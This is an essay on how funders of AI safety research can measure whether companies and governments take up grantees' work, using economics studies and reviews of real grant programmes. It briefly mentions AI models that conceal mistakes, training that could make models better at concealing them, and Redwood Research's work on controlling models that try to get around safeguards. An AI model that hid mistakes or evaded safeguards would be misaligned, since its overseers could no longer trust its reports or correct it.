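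Thinking Machines Lab is involved even more closely in the research it supports. Its training credits are for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download, and it had released two such models shortly before it announced the grants. It also lists questions it would like answered, such as whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills while barely improving the offensive ones. If a grantee finds a way and the company uses it, the company will have posed the question, supplied the computing and adopted the answer. The work could still have depended on a foundation that paid the researcher's salary, since credits can't cover living costs, but the foundation would have to show that the researcher had no other income for the work.

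### What two studies in other fields measured

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries, and all of them responded. He asked research executives to estimate what share of the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years.

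The firms reported that 11% of their products and 9% of their processes depended on academic research. It had been a very substantial help with a further 8% of products and 6% of processes. The share of products that depended on it ranged from 1% in oil to 27% in drugs. Without academic research, the firms thought, the innovations that depended on it would have been delayed by an average of at least nine years.

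These are executives' guesses about events that never happened, and Mansfield treats them cautiously, using eight years instead of nine in the calculations. Mansfield also asked what firms would have lost without any recent academic research, which is a much bigger loss than losing one grant.

A funder could still use this method by asking the people who run safety testing at each frontier developer which of their current tests and safeguards they would not have had, or would have had at least three months later, without outside research. A year is too long a threshold because a benchmark in this field can become obsolete in 18 months. The delay would also probably be shorter than nine years. Mansfield attributes the nine-year delay largely to firms having little incentive to do the research themselves, whereas AI developers have their own safety teams working on many of the same problems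 as grantees.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect of grants without asking anyone to imagine what would have happened otherwise. It covers 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2005. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out, so luck plays a large part in which applications near the cutoff get money.

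The team compared research areas in a given year, such as cancer research that relies on cell signalling. If an area had five applications near the cutoff, at $2 million each, and half of such applications typically succeeded, its expected funding was $5 million. If three succeeded, it received $6 million, a windfall of $1 million that had little to do with how promising the area was. The team checked whether areas with larger windfalls later led to more patents by private companies.

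An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two to three grants. The standard error was 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be from about zero to five. The count covered all related patents, including those that cited no NIH research. If public money had only replaced what companies would have spent anyway, that total would not have risen.

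About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. An AI safety funder that checks only the developer or the risk named in the grant application could miss a similar share of its results.

The study also shows how much the patent count depends on the rule for sharing credit. The average research area had 102 patents when every area that a patent drew on got full credit for it, but 12.8 when those areas split the credit equally.

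A later study by Azoulay and three co-authors, one of them an economist at Open Philanthropy, asked how new drugs would have fared if the NIH budget had been 40% smaller. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51.4% of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 had a patent that cited at least one study the cut would have put at risk. The share fell to 11.7% when the researchers counted only patents in which at least a quarter of the citations were to such studies. They warn that a single citation doesn't mean the drug could never have existed without the research. A funder that counts every system card citing its grantees is using the equivalent of the looser, single-citation measure.

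No AI safety funder makes enough grants to repeat the NIH analysis, but a funder can use the same idea on a small scale by following up with the applicants it narrowly rejected. The Alignment Project turned down up to 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted. A year later, the institute could ask those applicants whether they had found other money, when, and from whom. If 25 of the 41 had found it quickly, the estimated chance that a project would have found another funder would be about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The rejected proposals were probably somewhat weaker than the funded ones, so the chance for the funded projects may be higher. The answers would also show how often OpenAI or Anthropic had funded the rejected projects.

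## Looking for influence that was never written down

A funder needs a known case of uptake before it can estimate what a grant changed. Many cases stay unknown because nobody recorded them or because the people who did won't share the records. A funder that counts only documented uptake will therefore undervalue its grants, but it could take credit for almost anything if it simply assumed hidden influence.

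### Why the record is missing

Sometimes the method is a trade secret. Suppose Developer A finds that the university group's concealment test also helps it train models that write better code. The company then has a commercial reason to say nothing about the test. Companies have the most reason to hide the methods they find most valuable, so secrecy doesn't hide uptake at random. Strauss and colleagues write that AI companies increasingly keep research findings internal, and that outsiders cannot see their safety incident reports or internal test results.

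Advice given in private may leave no record even when nobody wants to hide it. Developer A's head of testing might phone the student who wrote the scoring rule and ask whether a strange result is worth worrying about. The answer could delay a release, but only the two of them would know about the call, and both may soon forget the details.

People can also forget where an idea came from once it becomes common sense. If every developer checks for concealed mistakes three years from now, engineers who join then will think the check is obvious. Interviewing them won't help, since they won't know where it came from. Old documents may help if they show who described the idea first and who repeated it. Even academics, who are supposed to name their sources, often don't. *Measuring knowledge spillovers* (Nelson, 2009) describes a 1986 study which found that academics cited only about 30% of the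 influences on their papers.

The influence of research is even harder to find when it stops someone from doing something. Developer A might plan to reward its models for good scores on the concealment test, read the group's warning that this could teach the models to conceal mistakes better, and drop the plan. Minutes of an internal meeting may mention the warning. But companies often drop plans because of cost or staffing, so the evaluator needs to know both that the plan existed and why the developer dropped it.

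Finally, the grant itself may be confidential. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of its grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to report their grants publicly. In the fund's report on the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues count 13 more such grantees, who received $529,819, and another 25, who received $790,251 and appear without their names. In these cases, a developer might publicly cite the grantee's paper, but only the fund and the grantee would know who had paid for the work.

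Some of these grantees work on subjects where publishing details could be dangerous, and others have personal reasons for privacy. Zhang thinks this original purpose has "been somewhat eroded" and some people may ask for anonymity just because a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other fund manager disagreed. Confidential grants can be important. One anonymous researcher received $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnology and win support for solutions from the people who could act on them. Zhang thought this might have been the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three. Outsiders can't check that judgment, and a tally of the fund's public grants would leave the grant out.

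### What industrial research managers reported

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to find out how public research reaches companies. In 1994, the Carnegie Mellon Survey asked managers of research and development (R&D) labs at American manufacturers how they used research from universities and government laboratories. *Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) found that this research reached the labs mainly through publications, conferences, informal exchange and consulting. *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001) used 1,267 responses from 34 groups of industries and ranked publications first, followed in order by informal contact with academics, conferences, consulting, contract research, hiring, joint ventures, patents and licences.

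Informal contact and consulting usually leave no record that an outsider can read. But Walsh also found that the channels tended to be used together. A company researcher who reads a paper may arrange to meet its author, so a private conversation often follows from a published paper, even if there is no record of what the author said.

The managers used research findings (29%) and new instruments and techniques (22%) much more than prototypes (8%). Of these, a safety benchmark is closest to an instrument. Public research also helped complete existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones, and help with a project under way is easy to forget.

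Public research was widely useful but rarely the main source of new projects. In 26 of the 34 industries, at least half of the respondents rated one or more fields of public research as at least moderately important, according to INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002). But 90% named customers as a source of new projects, and 74% named their own manufacturing operations. AI company staff interviewed by an evaluator will probably say more often that research helped a project than that it was the reason for it.

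The survey is old and covers manufacturing, but its main result has some support. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) notes that the survey's findings are strikingly consistent with those of a 1987 study of research managers. Drug companies were the main exception, because patents and licences mattered much more to them. AI safety research is seldom patented, and many grantees know company staff personally, so informal contact may matter even more than in manufacturing.

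### What citations missed

In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) compared managers' reports of using public research with the citations in their labs' patents. They matched answers from the Carnegie Mellon Survey to patents from 676 labs, linking a patent to a lab if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of it. They had to leave out labs without patents. In the full sample of 1,246 labs, about 52% reported using public research, and nearly a quarter of those had no patents in which to cite it.

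Among the labs that had patents, citations to scientific papers and similar documents matched the managers' reports better than citations to earlier patents did. Labs that got ideas for new projects from public research cited about 21% more of these documents than labs that didn't. But citations were not clearly related to consulting, contract research or joint research. They also did not reflect public research that helped a lab finish a project or contributed to its own basic research.

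Citations also varied for reasons unrelated to use. Labs with a stronger general habit of citing earlier work cited about 70% more public research for each standard deviation, although their managers did not report using more of it. Labs that relied more on secrecy cited about 12% less for each standard deviation. When one AI developer's system cards cite twice as many outside papers as another's, the reason may likewise be a difference in citation habits.

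Industry averages hid much of this variation. The share of patents citing public research had a correlation of 0.87 with the managers' reports across industries, but no citation measure had a correlation above 0.23 across individual labs. A funder comparing a handful of AI developers is in the same position as someone comparing individual labs.

Roach and Cohen tested how well each measure predicted a lab's innovative output. The part of the managers' answers that citations could not explain predicted output about as well as the citations themselves, so citations alone might understate the influence of public research "perhaps by half". They call this analysis illustrative, and it does not justify doubling a funder's count of known adoptions, because it concerns the effect of research on innovation, not the number of hidden users.

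Nelson was able to count companies that used recombinant DNA without citing it, which is rarely possible for a technique. Recombinant DNA is a method for inserting foreign genes into an organism, which Stanford University patented and licensed to companies. Stanford employed two people full-time to find companies using it, and 464 firms took licences. Only 55 of them ever cited the patents in their own patents, so counting citations would miss 88% of the licensees. Some licensees may never have done much with the technique, but of the 117 that brought a related product to market, only 21 cited the patents.

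Stanford found these users because it could charge them. Nobody has the same incentive to find out who uses a free benchmark, and AI companies don't need a licence to run one. Citations could miss as large a share of users in AI safety without anyone noticing.

### Finding out from people

Before naming any grantee, an evaluator with access to company staff should ask them what has changed in their work. An interview at Developer A might begin with "What do you do differently now when you check a model's code?" The evaluator would then ask what prompted each change, what the team had read and whom it had talked to. An unprompted mention of the university group is much better evidence of influence than a yes to "Did you use the group's test?"

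At the end of the interview, the evaluator can show a list of papers and ask which ones influenced the change. It helps to include a paper that came out too late to have influenced it. Suppose that 10 of 20 interviewees choose the group's paper and 4 choose the late one. If those 4 would choose any plausible paper, their answers can be set aside, which leaves 6 of 16 who chose the group's paper. The share that the paper influenced is then closer to 38% than to 50%.

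People answer more frankly in anonymous surveys, but safety teams are small and a few details can identify someone. A coin toss protects people better. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 26 of 40 people say yes, about 20 of them said it because their coin landed heads. The other 6 are among the 20 or so who answered truthfully, which gives a rate of 30%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%, so the method works better with hundreds of respondents than with one team.

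Dated predictions can provide evidence that a company took advice it never acknowledged. Suppose a research group privately advises Developer A to report separate scores for long and short programs, then files a prediction with its funder that the next system card will do this. If Developer A took the advice, the chance of seeing separate scores might be 0.8. Experts who don't know about the advice put the chance at 0.2. If the prediction comes true, an evaluator who initially put the probability that Developer A took the advice at 0.3 should raise it to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

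The group should deposit every prediction, including those that turn out wrong. If it cannot reveal the advice even to its funder, it can deposit a hash of the file and show the file later. A correct prediction may still mean only that Developer A had told the group its plans.

A record of a private briefing should include what the company was already doing, what the grantee recommended, and how staff responded. The grantee can write it the same day and email a summary to the people who attended. Any corrections they send make the record more reliable, and even if nobody replies, the email gives it a date.

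| Method | Memory | Courtesy | Confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | People remember the last step before a decision and forget what started the discussion | Staff may credit people they like or hope to work with | Those who know most may be able to say least |
| Anonymous survey | The same problem, with no interviewer to help with dates | Less pressure to be polite, but the grantee's friends are likelier to reply | Anonymity doesn't release anyone from a contract |
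| Dated prediction | Almost no problem | Almost no problem, if someone else scores it | The grantee may be unable to lodge what it knows |
| Briefing record | Little problem if the grantee writes it promptly | The grantee may mistake thanks for agreement | The agreement may forbid notes of the most important meetings |

Roach and Cohen acknowledge that poor recall and respondents' wish to give a respectable answer weaken their survey data. Combining methods helps most when their biases differ. An interview and an anonymous survey of the same people both rely on those people's faulty memories, whereas a briefing record from two years earlier does not.

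### Private information held by funders

Funders hear things that outsiders don't. In a 2026 post recruiting grantmakers, Coefficient Giving lists "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts" among its advantages. In the comments, the post's author mentions having "specific information that makes me bearish" about some organisations that another funder had supported, but doesn't say what it was.

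Coefficient plausibly knows more than the public. It has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and a grantee may tell its main funder about a private briefing or a failed project that it would never make public. But most of this information presumably comes from grantees, who want their grants renewed and, like the public, have an incomplete view of what companies do with their work. Coefficient may not have special access to the AI developers themselves.

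An outsider should ask what kind of private information supports a claim. If a funder reports only that a grantee said a developer uses its test, that adds little to what the grantee would say in public. It is much more informative to report that two people on the developer's testing team separately said they run the test, and a funder could often disclose this without naming the people or the company. If the funder doesn't describe its evidence, the outsider can rely only on the funder's general record, which is easier to judge if the funder publishes scored predictions, including the ones it got wrong.

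Another option is to let an independent reader examine the private evidence and publish a verdict, much as METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report. The reader would need to choose which claims to check, since a funder choosing its own examples will pick favorable ones.

Secrecy also hurts other funders. One reader of the recruitment post suggested that Coefficient share some of what it knows with the other funder, and another wanted public reflection on what went wrong with Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI. Some information has to stay private to protect the people who gave it, but that isn't a reason to withhold a funder's own conclusions about its past grants.

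### Estimating how many cases remain hidden

An evaluator with two separate sources can use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark.

In an invented example, documents reveal 12 adoptions of a funder's research and interviews reveal 10, with 4 adoptions in both. The interviews found 4 of the 12 documented adoptions, or one third. If they also found a third of all adoptions, then the 10 they revealed are a third of the total:

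12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two sources together contain 18 different adoptions, so the estimate implies another 12 that appear in neither. With such small numbers, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the evaluator had found 3 adoptions in both sources, the estimate would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24.

The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an adoption more likely to appear in the other. In practice it often does. A developer is more likely to write about a prominent test, and its staff are more likely to remember one. Suppose that there are really 40 adoptions, half of them prominent and half obscure:

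| | Actual adoptions | In documents | In interviews | In both (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Obscure | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 10 | 4.2 |

The evaluator would see almost the same numbers as before and estimate about 29 adoptions, 11 too few. The interviews found only a quarter of all adoptions but about a third of the documented ones, because most documented adoptions were prominent. Walsh's finding that the channels tend to occur together suggests that this problem is common. An adoption too secret for either source to reveal doesn't affect the estimate.

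Mistaken entries, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 2 of the 6 adoptions that appear only in interviews are polite exaggerations, the estimate should be 12 × 8 / 4, or 24. The evaluator may also not realize that a vague description in an interview refers to an adoption already in the documents, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

Nelson's data show how large such errors can be. Ninety firms cited the recombinant DNA patents and 464 took licences, with 55 in both groups. The formula gives 759 firms, although only 499 appear on either list. Stanford had two people searching full-time, so it probably didn't miss 260 users. More likely, some firms cited the patents without using the technique in a way that required a licence. Eleven of them applied for their own patents only after the licence requirement had expired.

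A funder should therefore treat the estimate as a reason to keep looking, and should not add the missing 12 adoptions to its list of results.

### Claims that nothing could refute

People can also use the arguments for taking hidden influence seriously to defend a false claim against any evidence. Suppose a grantee tells its funder, "We changed how AI companies think about deception, but they can't talk about it." The grantee can count a citation in a system card as support and blame secrecy if there is no citation. If staff say they have never heard of the grantee, it can reply that they absorbed the idea without learning its source. But if every possible finding fits the claim equally well, no finding can make the claim more probable.

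A milder version of the problem arises when a company publishes something that resembles a grantee's earlier work. Zhang and colleagues describe independent research on sparse autoencoders that the Long-Term Future Fund supported as "quite similar to research later published by Anthropic". A senior figure in technical AI safety objected that the two pieces of research had come out at around the same time and that Anthropic's was much more valuable. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that Anthropic took the idea from the fund's grantees, but a hurried reader could infer it. They also believe that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers, which would show that the company knew of them by then. It would be more useful to know whether Anthropic began its project before those researchers had shared anything.

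A credible claim of hidden influence needs at least two pieces of evidence. The first is a record from the time showing what the grantee told whom before the change. The second is confirmation from someone at the company or government who was close enough to the decision to know why it was made and has nothing to gain from the grant. That person can speak in confidence to the funder or an independent reader, but should be able to say what changed and what the team had been doing before. The grantee should also state what would make it withdraw the claim, such as evidence that the change was already planned before its briefing.

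If the research prevented something, the person also has to confirm that the team really planned to do it and that the research came up when the team dropped the plan. When an idea has become common sense, nobody may be able to confirm where it came from, so dated documents have to show it spreading from the grantee's work. If several groups proposed the idea at about the same time, the funder can claim only that it supported one of them.

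If either piece of evidence is missing, the funder should record the claim as unverified and leave it out of its results. It can ask again in a year or two, when the people involved may have changed jobs or the company may have published the method.

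## Judging a whole set of grants by its uptake

A funder that has traced a few of its grants will also want to know how well it chooses grants in general. Many funders answer with a list of successes, which can't show this because it leaves out the failures and the total number of grants. Suppose two funders each list six grants whose results a frontier developer used. Their lists could look the same even if one funder made 12 grants and the other made 600, which would make their success rates 50% and 1%.

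Some funders would reply that the rate doesn't matter. Under "hits-based giving", a funder expects most grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest. Manifund therefore argues that a few successes can prove the value of its whole programme. In principle, if one grant did more good than the entire programme cost, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant was useless, as long as none did serious harm. But to show this, the funder needs a total cost and a believable value for the success. The argument also doesn't help the funder choose better next time, because that requires comparing the grants that worked with the ones that didn't.

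### Three published attempts

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving published nine examples of "wins" from about ten years of AI safety grantmaking, as part of an appeal to donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. It did not explain how it had chosen the examples, and it included no failed grants and no total. It claims that a government body used or took up the research itself in only three of the nine: the Cybench and LAB-Bench benchmarks, Epoch AI's data on AI progress, and Redwood Research's work on keeping control of models that try to get around safeguards. Others describe earlier steps, such as 4,500 people enrolling in courses. A donor can learn from the list that grants like these sometimes work, but not how often.

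Manifund's 2026 review of its best early grants is more open about its method. A staff member asked Anthropic's Claude to rank all of Manifund's past regrants in retrospect, and Manifund presented the ones ranked first to fifth and eighth, without explaining why it skipped the sixth and seventh. The six total about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost by then. Manifund was raising money too, and it doesn't describe how the other 86% turned out. But it publishes a list of every regrant, so an outsider could find out.

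One of the six shows that a success can be only loosely connected to the grant. In October 2023, a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which later evaluated the welfare of Claude Opus 4. Manifund calls this the first officially commissioned evaluation of its kind, which implies that Anthropic wanted the work. This counts as uptake, but of work Eleos did after the grant, and Eleos has also raised more than $2 million from other funders.

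Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers every grant from two of the fund's rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, which avoids the problem of selecting only successful grants. Sempere set aside five of the 28 grants because of conflicts of interest and rated the other 23 after briefly searching Google and two online forums for each. The grantees had at least two years to produce something before the evaluation.

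| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better. If the six grants with very little information did too, the share would be 74%. Measured by money, the range is 41% to 76%, because those six grants were larger than average. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

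Sempere asked whether each grantee had achieved what the grant was for, so even a complete set of ratings like this one doesn't measure uptake. Sempere rated the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, "more successful than expected" because his average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Sempere pointed out that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which was still unknown.

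Readers also can't check most of the ratings, because Sempere published only two. Sempere kept the rest private partly because a quick judgement might be wrong and partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That seems fair to the individuals, and the totals are still useful without names. Because the set included failures, Sempere could also see that people who had already done similar work tended to do better.

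### What the fund did afterwards

Outsiders can cherry-pick failures just as funders cherry-pick successes, and one failed grant out of hundreds is no better evidence of a fund's judgement than one successful grant. Nicolae's *Review of Past Grants* (2024) criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for a $100,000 grant to develop a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Nearly two years after the grant, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The person who evaluated the grant for the fund agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects fail.

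In the discussion that followed, one of the fund's managers agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluations. They wrote that the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and that finding a better approach should probably be a priority for the next half-year. Outsiders can't tell whether the work was poor or its findings were just unwelcome. A funder can avoid this doubt by promising, before it knows the findings, to publish an evaluation along with any objections it has.

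The fund doesn't seem to have published a retrospective after that. In August 2026 it announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its managers were stepping back. They said its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, but did not assess the grants. EA Funds, which housed the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and considers the fund "highly impactful". Sempere's 28 grants were about 3% of that number of grants.

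EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, that will include some assessment of impact. The first is due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* had recommended the old fund, mainly because it had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. That recommendation was based on how the fund worked, not on what its grants had achieved. Giving What We Can does not extend it to the successor, and expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there is a record to review.

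A small funder has shown that it is possible to report on every grant. The blog Astral Codex Ten gave away about $3 million in two rounds, mostly outside AI. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers all 73 projects, including those that returned the money and those that never answered. One entry consists only of a note that no update came and that the blog's author couldn't find anything.

The updates are mostly in the grantees' own words, and the author was suspicious of some of the best ones. Lobbying groups looked like the most impressive grantees, but they may be better than scientists at sounding successful. The scientists could point to published papers, but the author found it hard to judge whether those papers had led to any useful change.

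### Later funding as a yardstick

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit whose other founders came from the UK AI Security Institute, and Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grant like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compares that with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all sources in 2023:

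0.2 × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million / $599,700 = 53

53 × $143,000 = $7.6 million

On this reckoning, one grant was worth more than the whole $5.2 million regranting budget. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution | 133 | $19.1 million |
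| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | 36 | $5.15 million |
| Later funders dilute the early ones | 27 | $3.9 million |

Manifund considers 20% conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the guaranteed part is counted, the early grant roughly equals the regranting budget instead of exceeding it.

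Manifund assumes that funders buy the same share of the organisation each year, but it doesn't reduce the early funders' share when later ones buy in. The last row corrects this by diluting the early funders' share, as would happen in a company. If each year's funders bought 20%, three more years of funding would leave the 2023 funders with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original share.

Even with better assumptions, the calculation would measure how much a later funder was willing to pay for future work. That amount depends partly on what the work costs. Resolution plans to buy a lot of computing and pay well above nonprofit norms, so it needs far more money than a group that had already solved its problem with pen and paper. The amount also depends on how much the later funder has to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and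 expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, so an equally good team could attract a much larger grant in 2026 than in 2024.

None of this is uptake, because Coefficient neither trains frontier models nor makes laws, and it is paying for research that it hopes somebody will use later. Resolution describes its plan as a set of bets that could all fail. To show uptake of Timaeus's earlier work, an evaluator would need to find a developer that had tried its methods. Timaeus has given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but these show only that people there noticed it.

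Later funding is some evidence that a seed funder chose well. Coefficient presumably examined the team carefully before committing so much of its own money, so its decision is better evidence of promise than Manifund's opinion of its own grant. A seed funder that often reaches good organisations first is doing something useful. But Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, an earlier Manifund review from 2025, thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that Manifund had helped it start several months sooner. The grant's main effect is therefore those extra months, which the multiple of 53 doesn't measure.

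Earlier funding can also lead to later funding. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had helped it win other grants. If funders copy each other, a series of grants can make a project look successful before anyone has used its results. One reader of Manifund's post proposed that large funders repay the small funders that backed a project first. This would reward small funders for acting quickly, but also for guessing what Coefficient likes, even though part of their value is that they sometimes disagree with it.

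Astral Codex Ten tried a similar calculation with start-ups that had come out of its grants and arrived at a notional value of $10 million for the charitable part of the programme. The author called this a sanity check rather than a real number, and such a figure is useful for little more than that.

### A better design

A funder can judge its grants much better by tracing a random sample of them together with all of the largest. Random selection stops anyone from picking favourites. The largest grants should all be included because they account for so much of the money and a sample could easily miss them.

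Suppose a funder has made 200 grants worth $100 million. An evaluator traces the 20 largest and 40 of the other 180, chosen at random, and spends two days on each. The fixed limit matters because people tend to keep searching when they expect a success and give up early when they don't. The evaluator sorts the results into three groups. "Use confirmed" means the evidence indicates that a company or government at least tried the result. "Nothing happened" also requires evidence, such as a grantee saying the project collapsed or an intended user saying they never tried the result. "Nothing found" means the two days ran out without an answer either way.

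Each of the 40 sampled grants stands for 4.5 of the smaller ones, so the evaluator multiplies those results by 4.5. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| | 20 largest | 40 sampled | Estimate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use confirmed | 9 | 6 | 9 + 27 = 36 |
| Nothing happened | 5 | 18 | 5 + 81 = 86 |
| Nothing found | 6 | 16 | 6 + 72 = 78 |

About 18% of the grants led to use that an evaluator could confirm in two days. The figure would be 57% if every grant marked "nothing found" had in fact led to use. With a sample this small, the estimate of 36 grants could also be off by about 18 in either direction. A funder that reported the 78 "nothing found" grants as failures would be claiming to know something it doesn't. The evaluator can narrow the range by spending two weeks on each of ten "nothing found" grants chosen at random. If two of the ten led to use, the best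 estimate for the whole set rises to about 26%.

The 120 days of basic tracing would cost $120,000 at $1,000 a day, or 0.12% of the grant money. In the discussion of Nicolae's post, one commenter suggested that funders spend 2% of their money on outside evaluation, and another thought 2–8% would be reasonable. The draw should also include confidential grants, with only the totals made public.

Sampling often misses rare successes. If a single small grant did most of the good, the evaluator in this example would have less than a one in four chance of drawing it. The $7,200 grant to Long would probably have gone unexamined. So the funder should also be able to nominate grants it is proud of, as long as the evaluator traces them the same way as the sampled ones and leaves them out of the percentages. The commenter who proposed the 2% also wanted funders to label their long shots in advance,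 so that they couldn't excuse any failed grant by calling it "hits-based".

A funder that scores its predictions still needs a representative sample. Open Philanthropy warned that its scored forecasts were not a random or necessarily representative sample of all the forecasts its staff had made. In-depth case studies have the same limitation. The UK government examined 36 research awards from one of its international development funds, in five clusters of case studies, to find out how the results had changed policy and practice. Studies like that can explain why research gets used, but a funder can't infer a success rate from them unless it chose the cases at random.

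### When to look

The right time to check for uptake depends on what the grant paid for. A benchmark may be obsolete within two years, so an evaluator should check on it after one year and again after two. An evaluator who waited five years might find no developer running it and miss that several once did. A theoretical result may not be used for a decade, because the systems it applies to may not exist yet. After two years, an evaluator can ask independent experts whether the theory is sound, but a lack of uptake at that point means very little.

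Funders should set the dates for checking uptake when they make the grants. Otherwise they can check early on the projects that start well and keep postponing the checks on the rest. Richardson's review listed a new publication, AI Frontiers, among the grants that fitted Manifund's programme less well. Dan Hendrycks, who had made the grant, objected that the publication had been running for only a couple of weeks. Richardson's complaint, however, was that Hendrycks had funded a project of his own organisation, which can be checked without waiting for results. Hendrycks suggested looking instead at his older grant for the WMDP benchmark, which Manifund listed among its successes a year later.

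GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, compares completed work with what it expected. It has directed more than $120 million to a vaccination programme in Nigeria, but its review concentrated on the first $17 million and on 2021 to 2023, the period for which it could make that comparison. Grants to influence governments were harder to review, and GiveWell reports challenges in looking back at $13 million of support for government advisory work, even though it has far more experience measuring results than any AI safety funder.

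A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't wait ten years to find out whether its theory grants were any good. It has to rely on expert review and accept that some verdicts on its grants will come too late to matter.

### Should funders reward uptake?

Companies most readily use what they already want. This is the main objection to renewing the grants that score well on uptake, as a funder that measures it will be tempted to do. Suppose one grant has a 90% chance of giving a developer a tool one month before it would have built its own. Another has a 10% chance of giving the developer a safeguard it would otherwise have lacked for two years. The second grant adds more months of use on average (2.4, compared with 0.9), but a funder that rewarded uptake would prefer the first.

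Research that criticises companies would fare worse on this measure, because a developer has little reason to adopt a test that makes its models look dangerous, or to credit the people who embarrassed it. Research for later systems has no users yet. Resolution argues that the companies' own experimental programmes are unlikely to give enough confidence in advance that a superintelligent system will be safe. If that is right, the research most worth funding may be work that no product team can use today.

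Grantees would also adapt, for example by asking friends at a developer to run a test once or add a citation. A citation added only for show would count as much as one that explains a decision. Some kinds of uptake may even increase the risk, yet a simple count would treat them as successes. Richardson was uneasy about a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark, because developers can use benchmarks to train more capable models. He pointed to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch.

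Supporters of judging grants by uptake reply that research can't reduce risk if nobody ever uses it. A paper on how to contain a dangerous model protects no one until somebody builds the containment. Without some test of usefulness, researchers can end up working on whatever interests other researchers, and they can justify almost any project by saying it will matter later.

The reply is right about the final result, and it is strongest for work meant for immediate use. If a grantee built a testing tool for developers and none has tried it after two years, the funder should find out why before paying for a second version. The reply is weaker for research that reaches its users indirectly. A theorem may reach a developer through three other papers, and a critical study may persuade a regulator to ask questions that the company would rather avoid. The regulator's use also counts as uptake,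 so funders should look for it there rather than wait for the company to cite the study.

The critics are right about incentives, but their argument only counts against paying for mentions. A funder can still trace use, comparing benchmarks with other benchmarks and theory with other theory, recording separately any use that mainly made models more capable, and giving no credit for a citation alone. It can also decide in advance how much of its budget goes to research that no one uses yet, and judge those grants by whether the work is sound and who would need it if the funder is right about the future.
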